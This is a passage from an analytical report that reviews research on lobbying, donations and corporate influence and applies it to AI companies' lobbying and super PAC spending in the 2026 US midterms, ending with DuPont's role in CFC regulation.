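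Simple comparisons between donations and votes can make donations look more or less influential than they are. If a company gives mostly to legislators who already agree with it, donations will be correlated with friendly votes even if the money changes nothing. If it gives mostly to undecided legislators, the money may look ineffective even when it works. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports that a 2003 review of research on campaign money found that over 75% of it was inconclusive or found the opposite of the expected effect. Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem with simple comparisons by running an experiment.

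### Whether donors get better meetings

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, each to meet with about a dozen of its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. None of the members had cosponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar representatives and picked one office from each group at random. That office received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors," while the other two received emails describing them as "local constituents." All the visitors had donated to political campaigns, so both descriptions were true. The emails didn't mention whom they had given to.

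| Most senior person offered | Visitors described as constituents (127 offices) | Visitors described as donors (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

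The word "donors" mostly affected who came to the meeting and had little effect on whether the office agreed to one. Eight of the 64 offices in the donor group offered the chief of staff or the representative, compared with three of the other 127. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the numbers are small.

Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the offices responded. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about votes. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the proportion was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

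The offices favored people who had donated to somebody, though not necessarily to their own representative. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a legislator might want to win a donor's next gift or keep it from going to an opponent. The super PACs of 2026 are not allowed to give money to candidates, but a network that can spend millions against a candidate gives legislators at least as much reason to be attentive.

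The evidence on access for large companies is weaker. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) describes a study by Brown and Huang of 2,286 meetings between corporate executives and federal officials, recorded in the Obama administration's White House visitor logs. Companies that lobbied more and gave more to Obama's campaigns were more likely to get meetings, and the share prices of companies with access did better. But the companies were not randomly assigned to donate, and successful companies may simply lobby, donate and meet officials more.

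### Contacts or expertise

Clients may pay lobbyists for their expertise or for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists still understood policy and procedure but lost a contact. Their revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had held powerful committee assignments.

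The drop in revenue did not continue an earlier decline, and it also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a version of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This counts against the explanation that the political troubles behind a senator's departure were already hurting the lobbyist's business. The evidence that clients pay for contacts is therefore strong, but it doesn't show whether they get a different policy for their money, because revenue reflects what clients expect and they could be wrong.

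Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians they had donated to, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Connected lobbyists tended to follow their politicians to new issues. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defense committee, a connected lobbyist became more likely to work on defense, which is hard to explain if clients were buying knowledge of health care.

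Expertise still had some value. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, experts were more likely than others to belong to the opposite party, so politicians seem to look beyond their allies for information. Expertise and connections both brought higher pay, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when it was in power, whereas specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their subject, because other lobbyists started working on it too.

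Both measures are rough. A lobbyist with one client may work on one issue without knowing much about it, and lobbyists may donate to politicians they have never spoken to. Official records also leave people out. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by roughly 10% to 20% when it hired former congressional officials who did not register as lobbyists. Counting only an AI lab's registered lobbyists will probably underestimate its contacts.

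### Nonprofits that agree with their donors

A company can also fund organizations that officials regard as independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) compared corporate grants with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. The study covered 629 foundations that shared a name with a large company, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. A grant of at least $5,000 made a nonprofit more likely to comment, within the next year, on a rule that the donor company had also commented on.

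Recent grantees' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The researchers checked that the grantees were not using the company's vocabulary to disagree with it. When recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

This weakens the argument that officials can protect themselves by listening to many groups. Suppose an official believes that a charity is three times as likely to endorse a good rule as a bad one, so its support triples the official's odds that the rule is good. If the charity always takes its donor's position, its support adds nothing to what the donor has already said, but an official who doesn't know about the grant will still triple the odds.

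The findings don't prove that nonprofits took positions in exchange for money. A company may choose groups that already agree with it, and the grant may pay for staff time to write a comment the group already wanted to write. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy would predict this. A similar discussion also doesn't mean that the rule changed, since agencies often discuss comments at length and then reject them.

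*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what companies give through PACs each year, and equal to 35% of spending on federal lobbying. Voters cannot easily see this giving, and they partly pay for it through the tax exemption.

### Whether money predicts who wins

Studies of policy outcomes are harder to reconcile. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues drew 98 issues at random from federal lobbying reports and followed them over four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified who was on each side, and added up each side's resources. Money was a poor predictor of which side won. On most of the issues, policy did not change, so the side that preferred the existing policy won.

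Part of the explanation is that wealthy groups were often on both sides, or shared a side with poor ones. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests. An industry that won favorable rules ten years ago only needs to prevent change, and its wealth will seem irrelevant because policy barely changes. The sample also can't include proposals that seemed so hopeless that nobody lobbied on them.

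In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that affluent people and interest groups each appeared to have substantial influence on national policy, while average citizens appeared to have almost none. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked whether people favored a particular policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. They then estimated the influence of all three in one statistical model.

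Critics have reanalyzed the same data. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects, and the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In 2017 J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of them.

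Gilens has replied to this kind of criticism that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them. If average citizens get what they want only when richer people want it too, their success is a matter of luck. The survey data can't show whether policy would have been different if average citizens had wanted something else.

The criticisms mainly concern affluent individuals, so they do less to weaken the finding about interest groups, which matters more for AI companies. But Gilens and Page recorded which side a group was on, not what it did, so they could not rule out that groups tended to support proposals that were going to pass anyway. Their data also predate super PACs.

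### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

None of these studies measured whether lobbying hurt anyone. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field by Bombardini and Trebbi, lists fully estimating the harm to the public as one of the main open questions. *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), by the International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel, is a rare attempt to connect lobbying to harm. They asked whether mortgage lenders that lobbied took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it.

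The economists matched about 250 lobbying companies to mortgage records covering almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Lobbying reports name specific bills, which let them separate lobbying on mortgage rules from lobbying on other subjects, such as money laundering. They assumed each company split its spending evenly among the subjects it listed, but another way of dividing it gave the same results.

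Their main measure of risk was the size of a loan divided by the borrower's income. On average, lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules had a ratio 0.15 higher than comparable lenders, about 8% of the overall average of 1.97. A stricter test compared each lender with itself over time:

loan-to-income ratio = b × log(lobbying in the previous year) + lender effect + area-and-year effect + other controls

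The lender effect removes anything permanent about a lender, such as a taste for risk. The area-and-year effect removes local conditions, such as a housing boom in Phoenix in 2005. The coefficient b then shows whether a lender's loans became riskier after it lobbied more. They became slightly riskier, and a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in lobbying went with a ratio 1% to 5% higher. Lobbying lenders also expanded faster, and the share of their loans that they sold to investors grew faster. Selling loans left them with less reason to care whether borrowers could repay.

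In 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in areas where lobbying lenders had gained market share faster. A typical difference in that growth was associated with a delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher. Lobbying lenders' stock prices fell further than other lenders' when Lehman Brothers collapsed, and rose when the government announced its bailout. Lenders that had lobbied on mortgage rules eventually received almost 60% of the bailout money.

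#### How far the method can go

Loans from lenders that lobby could fail more often because reckless lenders lobby more, even if lobbying itself causes no failures. In an invented example, 100 lenders are reckless and 10% of their loans fail, while 900 are careful and 2% of theirs fail. If every lender makes the same number of loans, and 60 of the reckless lenders and 90 of the careful ones lobby, 5.2% of the lobbying lenders' loans will fail, compared with 2.4% for the rest.

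Igan and colleagues tried several ways around the problem:

- They checked lobbying on other financial subjects. It did not go with riskier mortgages or more delinquency, so the pattern is not just a trait of lenders that like to lobby.
- They looked at states that passed laws against predatory lending. Lenders that lobbied more reduced their loan-to-income ratios more once a law was in force. This suggests that the rules restrained them, and therefore that looser rules mattered.
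- They used the distance between a lender's headquarters and Washington, which affects the cost of lobbying, to isolate growth in lobbying lenders' market share that local housing conditions had not caused. The link with delinquency became stronger.

The distance test addresses whether the spread of these lenders led to more delinquency. Even if it works perfectly, it doesn't show that the same lenders would have been more careful had they never lobbied. The lender effect in the main test doesn't show this either, because a lender that plans to take more risk next year has a reason to lobby this year. The economists don't interpret the link between lobbying and lending as causal.

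If lobbying persuades Congress to leave mortgage rules loose, the rules are loose for every lender, including those that never hired a lobbyist. Comparing lenders that lobbied with those that didn't misses this shared effect, which could be the largest harm. The paper tries to estimate it by comparing only lenders that didn't lobby, and finds that those with risky loans in 1999 still had riskier loans later. It attributes the gap to loose rules, but a risky lender would probably have stayed riskier than a careful one under any rules.

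Later studies examine whether lobbying changed what officials did. Igan and Lambert summarize several, but most are their own, so these are not independent confirmation. One study of 47 financial bills from 1999 to 2006 tracked legislators who changed position between versions of the same bill. A typical increase in lobbying was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the probability that a legislator switched toward deregulation. Of the bills that would have loosened the rules, 16% became law, while none of those that would have tightened them did.

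Lobbying was also associated with gentler supervision. Banks that lobbied were 44.7% less likely to face a severe enforcement action around the time of the crisis, after accounting for regulators' ratings of the banks' condition. When the government auctioned failed banks between 2007 and 2014, bidders that lobbied the banking regulators were 26.4 percentage points more likely to win. The study of these auctions estimates that the fund that protects depositors in effect transferred $7.4 billion to the lobbying bidders.

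Lenders may have believed that their loans were safe and told Congress so. Two findings count against this. The gap in risk widened in 2005–07, as signs of trouble appeared in the housing market, and lobbying lenders were quick to sell loans that they supposedly considered sound. Still, the study doesn't establish motive. Judged by Carpenter and Moss's test, the mortgage research provides strong evidence of harm, suggestive evidence that lobbying shifted policy, and weak evidence of intent. It is reasonable to conclude that lobbying probably contributed to the crisis, but not to put a number on how much.

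### What carries over to AI labs

The finding on access should apply to AI in general, since congressional offices have no more time for meetings about AI than for meetings about chemicals. It may not apply to the heads of the leading labs. Sam Altman can meet lawmakers without being identified as a donor, and OpenAI says it does not donate to candidates. Donations probably make more difference for investors, smaller companies and campaign groups, which might otherwise meet only a junior aide.

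Expertise may bring more influence in AI than it did in the study of 37,000 lobbyists. Specialists in most subjects had little bargaining power because other lobbyists could take up the subject when it became busy. But few people outside the labs know how an unreleased model behaves, and Dickinson cites a 2025 finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise," partly because the government pays too little. An official who can't check a claim has to rely on trust, so contacts and expertise may reinforce each other. For example, a senator's former aide who is hired by a lab can vouch for its engineers.

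Bombardini and Trebbi's *Competition and Political Organization* found that companies in concentrated industries with distinctive products lobby more on their own, while those in competitive industries rely more on a shared trade association. Since there are only a few AI labs, we would therefore expect them to often ask for provisions that suit them individually, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. But half a dozen labs are far too few for a comparison like the one of 9,000 mortgage lenders. It would be more practical to follow individual legislators through successive versions of a bill, as the study of the 47 financial bills did.

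Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest that the labs' money will matter less where the labs oppose each other, such as on how strict a federal standard should be before it overrides state law. This reassurance doesn't apply where they agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both want a national standard, for instance, and no opponent of one has comparable wealth. Officials who seek a second opinion from nonprofits and academics would need to know which of them the labs fund.

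The advantage of existing policy should also apply to AI lobbying, but it doesn't always favor the labs. In a state with no AI law, a company that wants none only has to stop bills from passing, but companies that want Congress to override state laws need a new law, and by December 2026 they had not obtained one.

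## Election spending in 2026 and what voters wanted

In 2026 the labs, their executives and their investors put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* adds up the federal disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. The three spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic without Nvidia spent less than $19 million in the first nine months of the year. Lobbying may have increased partly because members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

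The two AI super PAC networks spent at least $117 million on the midterms, according to Bloomberg's post-election figures, which NDTV Profit republished. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

### Companies, executives and investors

A gift from a company is a decision by its management, while executives and investors give their own money and may have other reasons for giving. The largest reported gifts connected to the labs were:

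| Donor | Connection | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | Two super PACs for state elections | $65 million (announced) |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | President of OpenAI and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
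| Greg and Anna Brockman | As above | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Elon Musk | His company SpaceX owns xAI | Various groups, mostly for Republicans | More than $445 million |

Meta is the only company in the table whose own money was meant for super PACs. The Los Angeles Times reported that it planned to give $20 million to a California group and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project. The figure for Andreessen and Horowitz comes from filings cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Silicon Valley loses its $600 million bet*, an Arabic summary of Financial Times reporting, reports both of the Brockmans' gifts.

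Musk's spending was larger than everyone else's combined, but it is hard to count as AI policy influence. He spent $205 million of it trying to elect one Republican senator in Texas, and he has many interests besides xAI. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future is easier to count as such because the network exists to shape AI policy. OpenAI's employees evidently saw the gift as the company's business too, since NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman dropped his second $25 million gift amid "massive pushback" from them.

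### What the filings leave out

Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* summarizes Leading the Future's filings up to October 14, 2026. Its main committee had received $75.98 million, barely more than the $75 million that the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave. If all their gifts went to this committee, these four people supplied nearly all its money. The network had advertised much larger sums, including $140 million at the start of the campaign, but those figures included pledges.

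The committee had paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding those transfers to the cost of the advertisements they funded counts the same money twice. Differences in what people count probably explain why White's tracker, as cited by Stan, shows only $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals can also include state races and policy advertising. Complete FEC figures don't exist yet. Akin's *Compliance Reminder* (2026) lists December 3 as the deadline for quarterly filers' post-election reports and January 31, 2027 for their year-end reports.

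Both networks have also kept some information from voters. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

On the other side, Public First Action does not have to name its donors and could not use Anthropic's $40 million for campaigning. If the $63 million total excludes policy advertising, all of it must have come from other donors, few of whom the public can identify. Besides Amodei, some Anthropic employees gave to Public First. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that outlets reported these gifts as either $1.26 million or $2.2 million.

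Anthropic was slow to disclose that its donations could not be used to influence elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, many news outlets reported that the first $20 million would fund campaign advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Anthropic revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

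The restriction also allows advertisements that look a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax law.

### Why win rates mislead

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won (85%), and two more were in races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%). The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network chose, rather than how effective its money was.

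A network that mostly backs favorites can expect most of its candidates to win even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance, an average of 41.2 will win (39.2 of the favorites and two of the others). Leading the Future mostly backed favorites in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

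The crypto super PAC Fairshake, which Leading the Future copied, had similar results. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the candidates Fairshake backed won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the PAC's overall success rate was about 92%.

Molly White, who tracks political spending by the technology industry, also counted results the morning after the election. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Counting only competitive races corrects for safe seats, but the result is still a poor measure of the labs' influence. Leading the Future spent money in only two of the twelve races. Three of the nine losses involved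 only crypto money, including the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups spent $64 million. Another loss was in Alabama, where the AI money came from Public First. One of the side's few wins was Manny Rutinel's in Colorado, but White notes that the other AI groups probably don't see it as a victory, because Public First had opposed his Republican opponent.

The national swing to the Democrats makes individual races even harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general election spending that supported winners. The share was 44% across all outside groups, 3% for the main Republican super PAC in Senate races, and 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Neither super PAC's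 figure measures how good its advertisements were.

Primaries are a better place to look for an effect because voters can't rely on party labels and fewer people vote. In a safe district, the primary also usually decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to TechCrunch figures cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. One of its candidates, Melissa Bean, won a House primary in Illinois, but Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* that the two industries mostly lost there.

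### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, the state assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, was the first major target of the campaign against AI regulation. Bores, who once worked for the data company Palantir, made the act central to his run for Congress in Manhattan. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the June primary was almost certain to take the seat.

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First then spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, this is more than Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the race, probably because of rounding and differences in what each source counts. By either total, the race accounted for more than 40% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

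Bores finished second to another state assemblymember, Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit calls Bores's defeat possibly Leading the Future's "highest-profile achievement," but the evidence that the network caused it is mixed. The side with less money won, and Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, may have had other advantages. An advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that a backlash against the advertisements had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The advocate also argued that Leading the Future did not celebrate because it knew it wasn't responsible. This inference is weak, because a group accused of buying an election has good reason not to boast about the result.

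The advertisements could have turned voters against Bores while also making him famous and bringing him $15 million in help. If each effect moved several thousand votes, the advertisements could have helped or hurt him overall. Polls taken before and after the main advertisements, or a comparison of neighborhoods that saw different numbers of them, would help separate the effects.

The consequences for policy are also uncertain. Congress lost a potential member who understood AI legislation in detail, but the district elected someone who had promised to work on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The spending also drew AI safety donors into the campaign and set off the protests inside OpenAI. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

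### The South Carolina Senate race

Among candidates in competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican whom President Trump had chosen for the race. Two committees, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan. White reports nearly $4.1 million for her primary runoff and the general election combined. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts American Mission's share at over $2 million.

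Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

Graham's defeat alone does not show that the industry's money backfired, though *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two campaigners in *In These Times*, includes it among its examples. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups spent little or nothing. Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements, or Andrews might have used the nickname anyway because data centers were unpopular. A fairer test would compare Graham's result, relative to Trump's in the state in 2024, with those of Republican candidates in similar states who received no AI money.

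### Influence without winning

A super PAC can affect policy without changing the result of any election. Suppose a legislator in a safe seat believes that sponsoring a strict AI bill creates a 10% chance of an $8 million campaign against her, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of renomination from 95% to 75%. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her overall chance of renomination by two percentage points. She may accept that risk for a cause she cares about, but not for one of twenty bills that a colleague has asked her to support. Every other legislator can make the same calculation after watching a single race, so a super PAC that pays for one campaign may influence hundreds of legislators.

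Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation, told WIRED that Leading the Future set out to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way. Some Democrats also seem to have received advice from their own side to stay quiet. In *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, Wilkins quotes the view that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing."

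Deterrence is difficult to prove because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. A legislator who stays silent may be afraid, or may not care about AI. Researchers could check whether, after Leading the Future began in August 2025, legislators facing difficult primaries sponsored fewer AI bills than colleagues without serious challengers. They could also ask departing members and their staff, who have less reason to hide that they were afraid.

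Public events suggest that any deterrent was limited. Illinois legislators passed their audit law almost unanimously in May 2026, when Leading the Future was already attacking Bores. The network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. After the election, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. But deterrence would mainly affect politicians who stayed quiet, and these examples come from those who spoke up.

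Public First's reputation may have had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Transformer argues that reports of Anthropic's backing made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future and made it politically safer to support stronger rules. If so, Anthropic's first $20 million influenced candidates who believed it could help them in an election, although its terms ruled that out.

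The industry also needs fewer supporters in Congress to block a law than its critics need to pass one. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," which means 41 senators can block most bills. This makes spending on safe seats look more sensible, since congressional offices tend to give donors better meetings and members in safe seats stay for many years. The 60-vote rule also makes it harder to pass a bill overriding state laws.

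### What voters said about AI

Polls should help reveal whether election money pulled policy away from what the public wants. They show that Americans are worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, and Pew had already found that most adults feared weak regulation.

Data centers provoked the strongest reaction. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area. Voters then rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. These votes are better evidence than polls because they had consequences, but they took place only in communities where the issue was already contentious.

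None of this shows that AI decided the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Voters can call several issues "major" in the same poll. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republicans, so the issue mattered less to them than party.

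The polls are also much less informative about the laws that the labs are fighting over. A voter who thinks AI is harmful might want independent audits, a ban on certain uses, higher taxes on AI companies or cheaper electricity. Few people have considered whether a federal audit requirement should override a state one, and those who haven't will often still give a pollster an answer. Such answers can change with the wording. Two groups could ask about the same preemption bill:

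- Should Congress replace 50 different sets of state AI rules with one national standard?
- Should Congress stop your state from enforcing its own AI safety law?

Both questions describe the bill accurately, but a majority of the same people could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Leading the Future and Public First could then each truthfully claim that the public was on its side. Something similar happened in CBS's polling on data centers earlier in the year. People were skeptical about having one nearby because of concerns about the environment and resources, but more thought data centers would be good for local tax revenue than bad.

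Readers should be especially cautious about polls by groups with a stake in the issue. The In These Times article reports that more than 77% of voters surveyed in part of Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers. The authors' organization, Make the Road Action, had been knocking on doors there as part of its campaign. People may give a friendly canvasser the answer they think the canvasser wants, and the group chose a region in the middle of a data center boom. A company can also commission several polls and publish only the one it likes. Readers should look for the exact question, the sample and any results the sponsor left out.

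Advertising can also change the opinion that a poll then measures. If a lab pays for a campaign for a national standard and support rises from 48% to 55%, the new majority is partly a result of its spending. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the advertisements informed or misled people. In 2026 the effect on opinion about AI in general was probably small, since the networks' campaign advertisements mostly avoided the subject and voters grew more hostile to data centers despite the industry's efforts. The risk is greater for technical questions such as preemption, where people have weaker opinions and may have heard about the issue only from an advertisement.

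The polls indicate that most Americans want the government to do more about AI, which counts against a federal law that overrides state rules and puts little in their place. The polls don't show whether most people would prefer the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft or the laws of Illinois and New York.

### Does public support make the spending legitimate?

Anthropic's broad position, that AI needs more regulation, is closer to majority opinion than Leading the Future's is. Anthropic's defenders can argue that spending in support of majority opinion differs from spending against it. Millions of people who each care a little about AI safety will rarely organize as well as a few investors with billions at stake, so a company that pays to promote the majority's view may bring policy closer to what voters want.

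Anthropic has also presented its spending as a counterweight. When it announced its first gift, it wrote that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts," according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Leading the Future did start first. If nobody had answered the attacks on Bores, other legislators would have learned that a candidate who regulates AI faces an $8 million campaign alone. A person could want unlimited political spending banned and still think that, while it is legal, one side shouldn't be the only one to use it.

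Critics can answer that public support doesn't give the public any control. A company that agrees with the majority this year may disagree with it next year, and its money will have the same influence either way. People who believe citizens have an equal claim to influence would object to the spending in both years. The company and the majority also agree only on general aims. Wanting stricter rules doesn't mean a voter approves of letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's leaked draft proposed, but a candidate grateful for the company's help may listen to it on both issues.

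The counterweight argument would justify roughly matching the other side's spending, but in the Bores race Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The argument also fails where the two networks agree. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI" funded mostly by technology money, and neither was set up to limit data centers, the AI issue on which voters were clearest. A candidate who wanted much slower AI development could not count on support from either network.

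One California race weakens the claim that only another AI company's money could have countered Leading the Future's spending. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. But voters were unusually hostile to the technology industry that year, so this one result doesn't show that small groups can usually compete.

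Anthropic's spending is easiest to defend as a temporary response to an opponent that was already spending. That defense would be more convincing if Public First Action named its donors and if Anthropic supported limits on both sides. The Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rules that keep outside groups independent of candidates, and an end to the legal doctrine that allows unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. A company could consistently spend money now while working for those reforms, but it would be inconsistent to defend its own spending as a necessity and oppose any limit on it.

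The Democratic Party has tried a narrower remedy. Libnanews reports that the party's national committee presented a rule in November under which candidates in the 2028 presidential primaries must denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups to take part in official debates. The party can't block the advertisements, and the rule doesn't cover those that deal only with a policy issue. Leading the Future, which still had just over $20 million after the midterms, intends to spend again in 2028.

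## Older industries where the results are known

It will take years to measure how the laws that follow the 2026 election affect safety, but some older industries can be studied now. DuPont, Philip Morris and Boeing each led a market and helped shape its safety rules. Researchers or official investigators later examined what the companies had known and wanted.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone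 molecules.

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and helped pay for research. But it also asked Congress to wait two or three years before regulating (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Federal agencies restricted CFC aerosols anyway. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions to other uses, DuPont helped organize a trade association to resist.

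DuPont later said in a position statement that waiting had seemed safe because it expected ozone loss to be gradual and scientific answers to come fairly soon. The evidence partly supported this view for a time. In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%.

British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 changed the politics of CFCs. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began calculating what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company came out in favor of international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont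 announced that it would stop making CFCs. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," an environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's decision with helping the ozone layer to heal, which scientists documented 30 years later.

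#### Science, substitutes and patents

DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily, because of the scientific consensus. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit mattered too. The most common CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete, and it stopped funding research on them when the threat of regulation faded. It expected the substitutes it eventually developed to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, which customers would pay only if governments restricted CFCs.

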